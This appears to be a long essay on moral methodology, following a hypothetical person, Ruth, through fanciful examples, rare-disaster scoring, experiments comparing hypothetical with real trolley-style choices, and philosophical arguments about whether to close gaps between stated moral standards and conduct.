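Ordinary cases often don't show which feature of a situation matters, because the features occur together. Everyone who has asked Ruth for directions was human and could also think, talk and suffer, so she can't tell from experience which of these facts made it wrong to harm them. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) separates these features by imagining a huge seven-legged alien with a snout that walks out of a spaceship and asks the way to the library. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to kill and eat the alien to see if it tastes good has to give up the belief that only humans matter morally.

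Stoner and Swartwood hold that a good example has to meet three conditions: most of the audience can form a definite judgement about it, they stand by that judgement after some thought, and the judgement really conflicts with the belief being tested. A realistic example can fail any of these. James Rachels described one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who, for the same reason, watches his cousin drown by accident. Stoner and Swartwood agree that the two men behave equally badly. But this refutes only the belief that killing is always worse than letting die, and Rachels's target was a medical code that forbade doctors to kill dying patients but sometimes allowed them to let those patients die. A defender of the code needs to believe only that killing is worse in that setting.

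Critics often complain that unlikely cases mislead people about real ones. In the ticking-bomb case, torturing a suspect is certain to save thousands of lives. Henry Shue objected that such examples add convenient features that reality lacks and leave out its unpleasant ones. Real officials struggle to identify the right suspect, and torture does not produce reliable testimony. Stoner and Swartwood accept this. They think the example shows only that torture is not wrong in every conceivable case, which is compatible with thinking it overwhelmingly likely to be wrong in practice. In 1978 Shue wrote that artificial cases make bad ethics, but by 2005 he warned only against basing institutional preparations on them.

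Stoner and Swartwood disagree with Hare less than it seems. They say it would be bad practice to take personal moral guidance from fanciful examples, and Hare uses imaginary situations in critical thinking whenever he puts one person in another's place. People can use unlikely cases to find out what they believe, and likely ones to decide which dispositions to build. If the alien case changes Ruth's mind about why cruelty is wrong, it will probably affect how she treats the animals she comes across every day.

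### Likely situations and familiar ones

The alien case exposes a conflict between two beliefs. To settle it in the alien's favour, Ruth has to trust her intuition about an alien more than her general belief about humans, and there is some reason not to. Butterfill's lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* give roughly this argument. Moral judgements that people don't infer from anything else come, at least indirectly, from fast mental processes. These processes trade accuracy for speed, so they work well enough for everyday purposes but go wrong in some other circumstances. Reflective equilibrium in effect finds the principles behind these judgements and applies them everywhere, so it will predictably lead to mistakes. Butterfill compares it to Aristotelian physics, which is useful within limits but wrong outside them.

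Intuitions about unfamiliar situations are poor starting points for moral principles, because evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared people for those situations. Intuitions about familiar situations are better, but principles based on them may not hold in unfamiliar ones. Butterfill considers using only familiar situations, but objects that people can't tell which situations are unfamiliar and have little need for a theory of the ones they already handle expertly.

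Philosophers have disputed several steps of this argument. Peter Railton argues that fast processes need not be unreliable in new circumstances. T. M. Scanlon holds that reflective equilibrium takes in every possible source of justification, so it does more than describe what the fast processes produce. Scanlon's reply is good if people revise their intuitions in light of other evidence, but much weaker if they only trade one intuition for another.

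Butterfill's second problem matters less for conduct than for theory. Ruth knows she ought to keep her promises, but she breaks three in ten. She doesn't need a theory that covers new cases to see that she should change.

A situation can also be likely without being familiar. Many people will one day have to help decide how long doctors should keep treating a dying parent. A great deal is at stake, and most people have no practice at it because it may happen only once or twice in a lifetime. Ruth's formula would count how often she expects to depart from her stated choice there, but that choice may be wrong. She should think hard about such a case in advance, even if she expects to do what she says.

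Listing situations together can change how Ruth judges them. In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that philosophers compare cases side by side, while people meet problems one at a time. He described an experiment in which people set compensation for a man shot by a robber in a shop. Some read that it was his regular shop, and others that he had gone there for the first time because his regular shop was closed. The median award was $100,000 higher for the second story, which is more poignant. People who saw both stories would have judged them alike. Kahneman agreed that comparison gives people a better chance of being consistent. Ruth might therefore compare situations when she works out her standards, and imagine each one alone when she forecasts what she will do.

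### Rare disasters

Ruth gave staying outside the burning building a severity of 1,000, which makes it about as bad as 67 years of her broken promises. She could reasonably think 1,000 is far too low. If she raises the figure to 100,000, the fire's score rises from 0.9 to 90 and makes up more than three-quarters of her new total of 117.

| Severity of staying outside | Score for the fire | Reduction per hour of rescue course |
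|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
| 20,000 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 1.5 |

Her promises score 15, and preparing to report a colleague removes 0.75 per hour. At 20,000, the fire is her largest gap, but preparing to report is still the better use of an hour. At 100,000, the fire is both her largest gap and the best use of an hour, so she should begin with the rescue course.

The fire's score depends on its frequency and its severity, and both numbers are guesses. Ruth assumed that she would face such a fire once in a thousand years, but the true figure could be once in a hundred or once in ten thousand. If each number could be ten times too high or too low, the true score could be anything from 0.9 to 9,000. The fire might matter less than any of her other problems, or far more than all of them. Her promises are much easier to score because she can count them.

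She could improve her guess about frequency by looking up how often fires happen where she lives, but she can't look up how many broken promises a life is worth. Severity also has no upper limit, so somebody can always describe a disaster bad enough to make up for a tiny probability. A one-in-a-million chance of doing something a billion times as bad as breaking a promise could score up to 1,000, even if nobody had any evidence for either number. Insisting on probabilities that the evidence supports would remove some invented disasters from the list, but not house fires, which do happen.

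A cap on severity would keep one entry from dominating the ranking. If Ruth capped severity at 10,000, the fire would score 9 and come third. With a cap of 20,000, it would score 18 and come first. The order would therefore depend on the cap, and she has no better grounds for choosing a cap than for choosing a severity. A cap also makes all disasters above it count equally, so failing to save one person could count the same as failing to save fifty.

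She could instead set a minimum frequency and ignore any situation she expects less than once in a hundred years. That would exclude the fire, along with drownings, car crashes and strangers collapsing in the street, if each were as rare for her as the fire. Yet twenty kinds of emergency, each expected once in a thousand years, add up to one emergency every fifty years, so Ruth could easily face one in her lifetime and have prepared for none. If she uses a minimum, she should apply it to broad groups, such as all emergencies in which a stranger might die.

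Rule consequentialists have tried treating disasters separately. Brad Hooker's ideal moral code includes a rule to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules. *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (Woodard, 2022) explains that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but only a much larger one can justify seriously injuring an innocent person. Woodard doubts that disasters involve a special kind of reason. Suppose you can prevent some harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate a friend's birthday, and the harm grows from trivial to disastrous. At some point you ought to break the promise. It is simpler to think that your reason to prevent harm has grown strong enough to outweigh the promise than that a different reason has taken its place. Where that point lies may be vague, and *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*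 (Woollard, 2022) counts it in favour of Hooker's theory that it allows for this.

Hooker's rule is about what to do when a disaster threatens, but Ruth has to decide how to prepare for one. She could still borrow the idea by taking emergencies off the main list and giving them a fixed share of her time, perhaps five of her forty hours. She would do best to spend it on preparations that take little time and help in many emergencies, such as a first-aid class. That share is also a guess, and if 100,000 is the right severity, five hours is probably too little. But if she has badly overestimated the danger, she loses at most five hours and still has 35 for her promises and her colleagues.

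## How far people's actions depart from what they say

Ruth guessed that she would keep quiet about a colleague's misconduct six times in ten. Her q for reporting, the chance that she will do something other than what she said, is therefore 0.6, which gives reporting a score of 12, below the 15 for promises. A q of 0.75 would make the scores equal, and a higher one would put reporting first. She can count her broken promises, but she has hardly ever had to decide whether to report someone.

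Psychologists have compared what people say about a moral choice with what they do when they face one. On average, groups act differently from how they answer. A person's answers also only weakly predict what she does, and many people choose differently when they face the same choice again.

### Groups that answer one way and act another

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive twenty electric shocks. They could pay up to £1 to weaken each shock, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. A random draw at the end would multiply whatever they had left by up to ten, so someone who paid nothing might go home with £200. The participants met the volunteer, felt a mild shock themselves, and watched the volunteer's hand react on what they believed was live video but was actually a recording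 of the experimenters' accomplice. Another 26 people only read a short description and said what they would do.

The readers said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money if it meant harming the volunteer, but all 20 people with real money kept some. The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict the results, and about three-quarters wrongly expected participants to do less harm when the choice was real.

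The groups were small, and the two tasks differed in more than whether the money was real. The readers answered one question about the whole £20, while the others made twenty separate decisions and could save a few pence on each. The researchers had also recruited the people with real money for a study of economic decisions, whereas the readers imagined taking part in a psychology experiment. FeldmanHall and colleagues thought the £11 difference was too large for the recruitment to explain. They are probably right, but it may not be a good measure of how far people depart from what they say.

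In other experiments, people have nothing to gain. Many of these are based on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) replaced the people with mice. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told each student that in twenty seconds five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. Of another 83 students who only read about the choice, 66% said they would press the button, compared with 84% who pressed it in the room.

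No mouse received a shock, and many students may have suspected this. When the experimenters asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%. Only 12 students had been completely sure, and most had felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. But a student who thought the shock was probably fake did not face quite the same choice that the readers imagined.

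An earlier experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) asked people to decide about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would take a meal from one other child instead. Among British participants, 91% predicted they would click and 80% did. Among Chinese participants, 73% predicted they would and 49% did.

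People may feel differently about redistributing pain than about redistributing meals, or treat mice differently from children. Bostyn and Roets (2019) pointed out in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the children would not have had these meals without the experiment, so even those who lost meals lost only something extra. The children were also on another continent and would not be affected for weeks, while the students with the mice could see the animals in front of them.

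These percentages limit the average value of q. Suppose the students in the room would have answered like the readers, who came from the same pool of students. Then 66% would have said they would press and 84% pressed, so at least 18% acted against the answer they would have given. The figure could be as high as 50%, if all 34% who would have said no pressed and all 16% who didn't press would have said yes. If answers and actions were independent, it would be 0.66 × 0.16 + 0.34 × 0.84, or about 39%.

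| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted | Lowest average q | Average q if answers and actions are unrelated | Highest average q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 66% | 84% | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

If the average differs between what people say they would do and what they actually do, some of them must have departed from their answers, but the difference can understate how many. If as many people switched from yes to no as from no to yes, the average would not change.

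Ruth can't correct her own forecasts by assuming that she will always behave worse than she says. That assumption would have worked for the people with £20, but the students with the mice were more willing to harm one to spare five than the readers had been, and the participants with the meals were less willing. Whether either change was for the worse depends on whether it is right to harm one to spare five.

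Ruth can't take a figure from a laboratory experiment either. *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025) makes this point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger stronger and stronger shocks. In the famous version, 65% went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In other versions, the share who obeyed varied greatly with the location, the closeness of the victim and the status of the experimenter. Ruth's situation, in which she has to report someone at the office she has lunch with, differs from the famous version more than any of these did.

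### How well answers predict a person's own conduct

A group average would be enough to predict how Ruth acts if everybody were alike. Her own answers can improve the prediction only if people who answer differently also act differently.

One or two weeks before they saw the mice, the students in the real experiment had rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether the students who approved more were more likely to press the button. They reported an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of pressing are multiplied when the rating rises by one point. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. The ratio was 1.35 for the students with real mice, which was too close to 1 to rule out chance, and 2.14 for the readers, which was statistically significant.

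In the room, where 84% pressed, an odds ratio of 1.35 raises the chance of pressing to about 88%. Among readers, 66% of whom said they would press, a ratio of 2.14 raises the chance of saying so to about 81%. The ratings did predict how the students in the room felt. Those who approved more of sacrificing one doubted their choice less, were less uncomfortable and, if they pressed, did so sooner.

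The study drew several objections. Joshua Greene, a psychologist who has done much of the research on trolley problems, and his colleague Dillon Plunkett reanalysed the data. The students had rated how appropriate it would be to do nothing, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted this from their rating of acting. The difference predicted what students did with the real mice, though only on the more lenient of two standard tests. Bostyn and Roets replied that a student who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as one who finds both unacceptable. They added that even if there is a small effect, hypothetical answers are still a poor guide to what people do.

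Evans and Brandt (2019) raised a different problem. A significant result for the readers and a non-significant one for the others do not prove that the ratings were a better predictor for the readers. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and explained that they had not planned a large enough study for that test. The data seem to fit a weak relationship better than a strong one, but we can't tell from them whether there is a weak relationship or none.

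*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment with human volunteers, found a relationship between what people say and what they do. It comprised two studies with 794 participants in all. Each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to get a painful but safe shock, and the participant could do nothing or have the third person shocked instead. The three people were working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real, which removes the main doubt about the experiment with mice.

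In the first study, the researchers varied how close the participant had to get to the third person. Bostyn's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes the close version, in which the participant walked up to the third person, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder. In the second study, the researchers varied how many of the three were men or women. Neither change significantly affected what people chose.

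Two weeks earlier, the participants had judged a set of imaginary dilemmas, including a trolley problem and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout but would also hit a kindergarten. In the published paper, Bostyn and colleagues conclude that such answers "moderately predict" what people did with the shocks, but Bostyn's article for general readers calls the connection "only very modest".

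He treats the earlier answers as people's predictions about their own morality, which seems too strong. A person who refuses to bomb a kindergarten has not predicted whether they would give an adult volunteer a brief shock. The connection may be weak partly because the two cases are so different, rather than because people do not know themselves. The students who faced the real mice had not said beforehand whether they would press the button either. So neither experiment measures q directly. That would require asking people what they would do in a particular situation and then putting them in it.

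The participants' explanations suggest another reason why the connection was weak. Some gave reasons philosophers would expect, saying that it is better for one person to suffer than two, or that they would not actively harm anybody. Others thought a shock is easier to bear in company. One of them said that the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the pair had each other. Someone who reasons like this may let the pair be shocked because she cares about how much people suffer, yet make the same choice as someone who refuses on principle to cause harm. Her answers about trolleys would not have shown which reason she had.

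Hypothetical answers may still reflect a lasting disposition. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) went back to 301 people who had answered trolley problems online four to five years before. This time, bags of money lay on the tracks, and each bag was another participant's $1 bonus. Each person made fifteen choices with different numbers of bags on the two tracks. People who had always saved the greater number of lives in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to always save the greater number of bonuses.

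The connection lasted a long time, but some of the fifteen choices were easy because one track was empty. When Dickinson counted only the choices that meant destroying somebody's bonus to save more, the advantage fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant. A dollar is also very little to lose, and most people made the choices that saved the most money, whatever they had said before.

When what people say is only weakly connected to what they do, an individual's q can depend heavily on which answer she gave. If what the students said about the mice had no bearing on what they did, a student who said she would press would have a q of 0.16, because 84% of all the students pressed, and one who said she would not press would have a q of 0.84. A slight connection barely changes these values. If 86% of those who said yes pressed, then about 80% of those who said no must have pressed too,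 so the values of q would be 0.14 and 0.80.

A person can usually predict her own actions correctly, even without insight into herself, by assuming she will do what most people do. If she expects to be an exception, she will usually be wrong unless she has better evidence than what she says she would do. If most people in Ruth's position keep quiet about a colleague, her sincere statement that she would report him should lower her estimate of q only a little.

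### Choosing differently the second time

After making their choice, Bostyn's participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks. They then had to choose again, with the same three people and the same options. Across the two studies, about a third changed their decision. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) reported 35% in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants.

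Bostyn adds that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. About two-thirds of people repeated their choice, but this can happen by chance when one option is much more popular in both rounds. For example, if 77% choose to shock the one person in each round and the two choices are unrelated, about 65% of people will make the same choice twice and 35% will switch.

People who switched mostly wanted to spread the pain fairly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one participant said. Others did not want to decide who suffered, including one who felt that fate had decided where everyone sat.

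The switchers acted to minimise harm in one round and refused to cause it in the other. The two choices were not really the same, because somebody had already been hurt by the second round. A researcher who looks only for people who follow one principle throughout will find the switchers inconsistent. The totals over both rounds show what a participant could achieve by switching.

| Choices over two rounds | Shocks to each of the pair | Shocks to the third person | Total shocks |
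|---|---|---|---|
| Shock the third person both times | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch, in either order | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shock the pair both times | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Shocking the third person twice requires the fewest shocks, but one person receives them all. Switching adds one shock, but nobody is shocked twice. A participant who thinks sharing the burden equally justifies the extra shock follows that view in both rounds by switching, and would be inconsistent if she didn't. Someone who cares only about total pain could also switch, if she believed a second shock is more than twice as bad as a first.

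Fairness excuses a person's switch only if she would have accepted fairness as a reason before the first round. Almost any pair of choices fits some principle, so she could invent one afterwards. A simple test would be to ask her in advance what she would do if the choice came up twice.

If she had said "I would always shock the one" and then switched, her q would be 0 for first occasions and 1 for second ones. Pooling the two would give 0.5, which is wrong for both. If she had said "I would take turns", q would be 0 throughout. Her conduct is the same in both cases, and she appears unstable in the first only because her stated choice didn't mention taking turns.

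Other people may switch for no reason they would defend. Suppose someone sincerely believes she should always spare the greater number, but does so only seven times in ten, depending on her mood. Her q is 0.3 on every occasion, and a more detailed statement of her views would not lower it. Telling these two people apart requires asking why they switched as well as counting how often they did.

Ruth's past choices can also affect what she does now. Suppose she let Tom off last year when he padded his expenses, and now finds that Jane has done the same. She has said that she would report anyone, but it seems unfair to report Jane for something that Tom got away with. Fairness pushes Ruth to repeat her first choice, whereas it led people in the laboratory to reverse theirs.

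If letting Tom off raises her chance of keeping quiet from 0.6 to 0.9, the score for reporting rises from 12 to 18 and passes the score for promises. Her list should therefore separate the first colleague from any later ones. She also has to decide whether to accept fairness to Jane as a reason for silence or to treat letting Tom off as a mistake she shouldn't repeat.

### Whether people can forecast themselves better

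The people in Cambridge who had only read about the shocks were badly wrong about how much money people would keep. FeldmanHall and colleagues suspected that the short description left too much to the imagination, so they tried three fuller versions with new participants, all with imaginary money and shocks.

- 63 people read a longer description.
- 18 people worked through all twenty decisions on a computer.
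- 15 people also met the other volunteer and felt a sample shock.

The amount people said they would keep rose with each version. In the last version, it was almost exactly what people had kept when the money was real.

FeldmanHall and colleagues attributed the original gap partly to the temptation of real money. The last version of their experiment casts doubt on this, because people kept as much of an imaginary £20 as of a real £20. The details of the situation, and perhaps having twenty chances to be a little selfish, seem to have mattered more. This is encouraging, because people can imagine such details in advance without arranging a real temptation.

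When Ruth asks herself whether she would report a colleague, she is picturing something like the short description. She could instead imagine finding the false receipt, looking up whom to tell, writing his name in an email and meeting him in the corridor the next morning, and ask at each step whether she would carry on. The experiment gives her some reason to expect a more accurate answer this way, but its most accurate version also required a laboratory, a machine and an accomplice. It also compared the averages of different groups and did not test whether any one person's forecast improved.

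Extra details can also mislead. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people are less willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good when they feel physically closer to that person. But closeness made no significant difference when Bostyn's participants had to choose who got a real shock.

In a later experiment on meals for children in Uganda, Colman, Gold and Pulford let some participants save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat. Fewer people judged dragging the photograph permissible than clicking the switch, but participants were not significantly less likely to do it. A detail that makes an act seem worse when people imagine it may not make them less likely to do it.

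Judgements can also change when a decision is real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, asked 1,215 people whether a man should save five others from a loss by causing one person to suffer it. When the threat was a runaway train, more people thought he should act if he was a passenger than if he was a bystander. More people also thought he should act if he was in the audience of a game show than if he was a contestant, when five contestants stood to lose £200,000 each.

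The researchers then staged the game show in a laboratory, so people were judging a real decision. Their opinions about what the person ought to do returned to the pattern for the train case. If Ruth's view of what she ought to do might shift in the same way, she should write it down again after a real case and compare the two versions.

Ruth's mood when she makes the forecast may matter too. Colman, Gold and Pulford suggest that the economist George Loewenstein's "hot–cold empathy gap" could explain why people mispredict their moral choices. Calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will affect what they want and do. If so, Ruth would do better to make her forecasts when she is tired and running late than on a quiet Sunday. None of these experiments tested that advice, but trying it takes little effort.

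She can base q on what most people do, as she would for a stranger, only if she knows what they do. Three-quarters of the people FeldmanHall and colleagues surveyed wrongly expected real stakes to make others kinder, so she can't safely rely on general impressions of human nature. Figures from her employer on how often staff report misconduct would be better, if anyone has collected them.

Her own record is the best evidence when it includes enough cases. If she breaks 15 of 50 promises in a year, her estimate of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.13. But she discovers misconduct only once every two years, so after a decade she would have about five cases and a margin of more than 0.4. She will probably never know from experience whether her q for reporting is 0.6 or 0.75.

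She may not need to know q, her true chance of keeping quiet, to decide where to begin. Preparing to report took eight hours and halved q, which made it a better use of an hour than the diary of promises. If preparing would halve q whatever its starting value, it remains the better use of an hour as long as her true q is above 0.2, even if her own estimate is badly wrong.

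## Whether to close a gap, and from which side

Ruth thinks she ought to report a colleague's misconduct, but she expects to keep quiet six times in ten. She could try to report more often, or decide that she has no duty to report. She could also leave things as they are, if there is nothing wrong with saying one thing and doing another. People who argue for closing such gaps usually assume that inconsistency is a fault, but not everyone agrees.

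### Arguments for consistency

One argument is that inconsistent views give people no guidance:

1. People need moral views in order to decide what to do.
2. If someone's views imply both that she ought to report Jane and that she ought not to, she cannot follow them.
3. So inconsistent views defeat the purpose of having moral views.

Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, credits a version of this argument to the philosopher Allan Gibbard and doubts that it proves much. Paralysis is uncommon, because most moral judgements come quickly and without effort. People who contradict themselves may still have a clear answer each time, such as calling a policy safe when told it has a 90% chance of success and risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. A consistent theory can also be harder to use than a jumble of intuitions, since a strict utilitarian would have to work out the consequences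 of every option.

In the first of two essays from 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the stronger point that even a person who doesn't mind being inconsistent can't carry out contradictory plans, such as giving everyone equal consideration and also giving friends extra help. If Ruth plans to treat all her colleagues alike, but also to let off her friends and report everyone else, she will fail at something whatever she does. This seems right, but it doesn't tell her which plan to drop. It also doesn't apply to the gap between what she thinks she ought to do and what she does, because people can easily think they ought to report someone and still keep quiet.

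Another argument is that people should treat like cases alike:

1. Two cases deserve the same verdict unless they differ in a way that matters morally.
2. A difference matters morally only if some more general moral distinction explains why.
3. So people should give up distinctions that have no such explanation.

Shelly Kagan, a consequentialist philosopher, calls these "dangling distinctions". He imagines a slaveholder who notices that skin colour predicts his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone who is being whipped. Finding the pattern does not justify it. But the second premise is doubtful, because explanations have to stop somewhere. As Zhao points out, most people still think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even if they can't derive this from anything deeper.

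Ruth never reports her friends, and she may think friendship is a reason that needs no further explanation. The first premise still gives her some reason to reconsider. If friendship excuses her silence, it also excuses Jane's friends when they keep quiet about Jane, even if Jane has cheated Ruth.

The last argument is that other people can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose somebody prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples, and will pay £1 for each swap she likes. She starts with an apple and pays to swap it for grapes, then for a pear, then for an orange, and finally for an apple. She has an apple again but has lost £4. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they conclude that she should stop having circular preferences.

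Carlsmith used to like this argument and now likes it less. Few people ever meet a trader who leads them round in a circle, and someone who expects this can pick one fruit and keep it. To break the circle, she also has to give up a preference she really has. If the preferences are about lives rather than fruit, each may matter far more to her than £4.

He finds a different problem with circular preferences more serious. One ticket gives an even chance of an apple or a pear, and another gives an even chance of an orange or grapes. She prefers the apple to the orange and the pear to the grapes, so the first ticket looks better. But she also prefers the grapes to the apple and the orange to the pear, so the second looks better. She would have to choose each ticket over the other, which is impossible.

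### Consistency as one preference among others

*To Be Particular About Morality*, a LessWrong post, assumes that there is no objective moral truth and treats the wish to be consistent as one more preference to weigh against the rest. Someone might pay $5 to do a good deed on each of a hundred separate occasions, but refuse to pay $500 to do a hundred such deeds at once. On this view, she has a problem only if she cares about the totals. Other people could easily manipulate her, but that too is a problem only if she minds.

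The post describes two imaginary thinkers, B and C, who do care about totals. B looks for general principles that mostly fit his intuitions, then follows those principles even where they clash with an intuition. C keeps her intuitions about particular cases. She adopts a general principle only if she cares more about being consistent with it than about all the intuitions she would have to override.

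B and C would both pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one. B would also push a man in front of the trolley to save the five, because the numbers are the same. C would not, because she is more averse to pushing someone to his death than to pulling a lever. Pulling the lever might feel as bad to her as losing two lives, and pushing the man as bad as losing four and a half. A net gain of four lives would be enough for her to pull the lever but not to push the man, and a net gain of five would be enough for both.

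B complains that feelings are arbitrary and that C might wake up caring less about the man. "Then I would push him tomorrow," C replies. "But I won't today." She admits that this bothers her a bit, but says that changing her morality to avoid it would bother her more.

C is not contradicting herself about the lever and the push. She could announce her threshold in advance and keep to it, so she need not have a gap. But if she tells people on Monday that she wouldn't push, and pushes on Tuesday, those who relied on her answer have grounds to complain, whatever her own preferences are. The post doesn't consider these people. Ruth's employer, for instance, may leave the accounts unchecked because she has said she would report any fraud she saw.

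C's defence also depends on there being no moral truth. If there is one, two contradictory moral beliefs can't both be true, so anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to remove the contradiction. Zhao thinks people who believe in moral truth may even have a reason to give up some intuitions for a simpler theory. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, and a separate duty may or may not forbid each one. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of right and wrong. If instead a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are twenty candidates for it, there are at most twenty patterns. A single-feature theory that fits people's judgements would then start with an advantage of about fifty to one.

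But the calculation treats all 1,024 patterns as equally likely. Hardly anyone who believes in separate duties thinks injuring people is as likely to be permissible as wrong, so the real advantage must be much smaller.

### Errors and values

In *Human errors, human values*, another LessWrong post, Phil Goetz asks how a person whose reactions don't fit together can tell which are errors and which are part of what she values. He had argued that people want criminals to suffer even if a painless and cheaper method would prevent crime just as well. Most of his readers called this an error, because the desire to punish evolved to reduce crime and there are now better ways to do that. But sexual desire evolved for reproduction, and few people would conclude that they should get rid of it because there are more efficient ways to reproduce than going to bars to find a partner. Knowing what a reaction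 evolved to do therefore isn't enough to decide whether to keep it.

One commenter answered that people draw the line by choosing which similarities to endorse. If someone judged a runaway trolley differently from a runaway subway car, we would call the difference an error, because we think the cases are alike. Utilitarians think that pulling the lever and pushing the man are alike too, and they care more about this similarity than about the intuition against pushing. This describes what people do well, but choosing which similarities to endorse is itself a moral choice, so Ruth still has to decide whether a friend's fraud is like a stranger's.

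In his second essay, Carlsmith explains why someone who doesn't believe in moral truth might still look for general principles. One reason is to find out what she is really doing. A man who says he treats all men as equals, but owns slaves, is wrong about himself. Pointing this out doesn't force him to free anyone, but he can no longer think of himself as he did.

Another reason to close a gap is to choose what to stand for. Someone eating pork chops hears about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped crate, beats it and plans to eat it. She is horrified, but when she remembers that many pigs live much the same way, she feels nothing. She wonders whether dogs' soft fur explains the difference, but the thought of a hippo in a crate upsets her too. Eventually she works out that she sympathises with whichever animals her culture treats well, so in a culture that was cruel to dogs she would have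 felt nothing for the dog.

She could keep eating pork without contradicting herself. But she now knows what her habits support and can decide whether she wants to support it. If she gives up pork because pigs suffer, Carlsmith would say that she cares about pigs, even if she never feels for them what she feels for dogs. He admits that this sort of self-examination takes time that could go to other things.

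These arguments give Ruth good reasons to investigate her gap, but the mismatch itself is probably not the main problem. If she ought to report Jane, her silence is wrong because of what Jane continues to do, and it would be just as wrong if Ruth had never mentioned reporting. If she has no such duty, her silence may be fine and her judgement needs correcting.

### Why the gap is there

Suppose Ruth discovers that Jane has claimed expenses for a train journey she never made. In January Ruth said she ought to report anyone who did this, but she keeps quiet. Her silence has at least four possible explanations.

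She may have been weak-willed. If so, she thought she ought to report Jane even as she put the receipt back in the file, and she still thinks so later. She regrets her silence and wishes somebody had made her speak up, so she should change her conduct.

Ruth's standard may have been too high. The best evidence is how she judges other people. If a friend at another firm once kept quiet in the same position and she thought no worse of him, she probably never believed that everybody has to report everything, and she should change what she says.

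Exhaustion is weaker evidence that a standard is overstated. *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)* warns that people who try to live by explicit ideals often burn out or become disillusioned, and then do less good than they would have done in a more balanced life. This is a reason to live by a less demanding standard, but a standard can be correct even if aiming at it every day is a bad idea, as Hare's two-level view allows.

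Ruth's description of the situation may have left something out. In January she pictured someone stealing from the firm, whereas Jane claimed £12 and has already paid it back. Ruth can test this by adding the missing detail and asking herself what she would have said in January. Better still, she can put the full story to someone who doesn't know what she did. If the answer is that nobody needs to report Jane, Ruth should correct the entry on her list, but she doesn't need to change her standard or her conduct. But the detail has to affect what is right. Ruth's tiredness may explain why she kept quiet, but it doesn't change what she ought to have done.

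Finally, she may have changed her mind. Perhaps she saw the firm ruin somebody's career over a small sum and decided that reporting does more harm than good. A real change of mind should last after the pressure has passed, and it should apply to people she dislikes. If she believes she needn't report anyone while she is holding Jane's receipt, but returns to her old view by the weekend, she was probably making an excuse.

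The table sets out what Ruth might think about reporting Jane at different times.

| Explanation | In January | With the receipt in her hand | A month later | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | I ought to | I ought to | I ought to | Conduct |
| Overstated standard | I ought to, though I excuse others | Unsure | Nobody has to | Stated choice |
| Missing information | I ought to, but not if I had known the details | I needn't | I needn't | Description |
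| Change of mind | I ought to, even with the details | I needn't | I needn't | Stated choice |
| Excuse | I ought to | I needn't | I ought to | Conduct |

She would have to write her view down each time, because she may misremember it later. The explanations can also overlap: if her standard is somewhat too high and her will somewhat weak, she should adjust both her standard and her conduct. She also has a motive to misdiagnose herself, since in three of the five rows she can carry on as before. She might ask what she would conclude if Jane had kept quiet about her.

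### Would you take the pill?

Ruth could also go back to the pill test in *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill and an allergy sufferer accepts one that would stop her reacting to pollen. But she would not shut down her whole immune system, because it also fights infections.

The post compares moral reactions to the automatic alerts that wake computer engineers at night. Engineers remove false alarms, keep the real ones, and sometimes add an alert for a fault they had been missing. In the same way, a person who thinks something is morally important should refuse a pill that would stop her noticing it and want one that would help her notice it more reliably.

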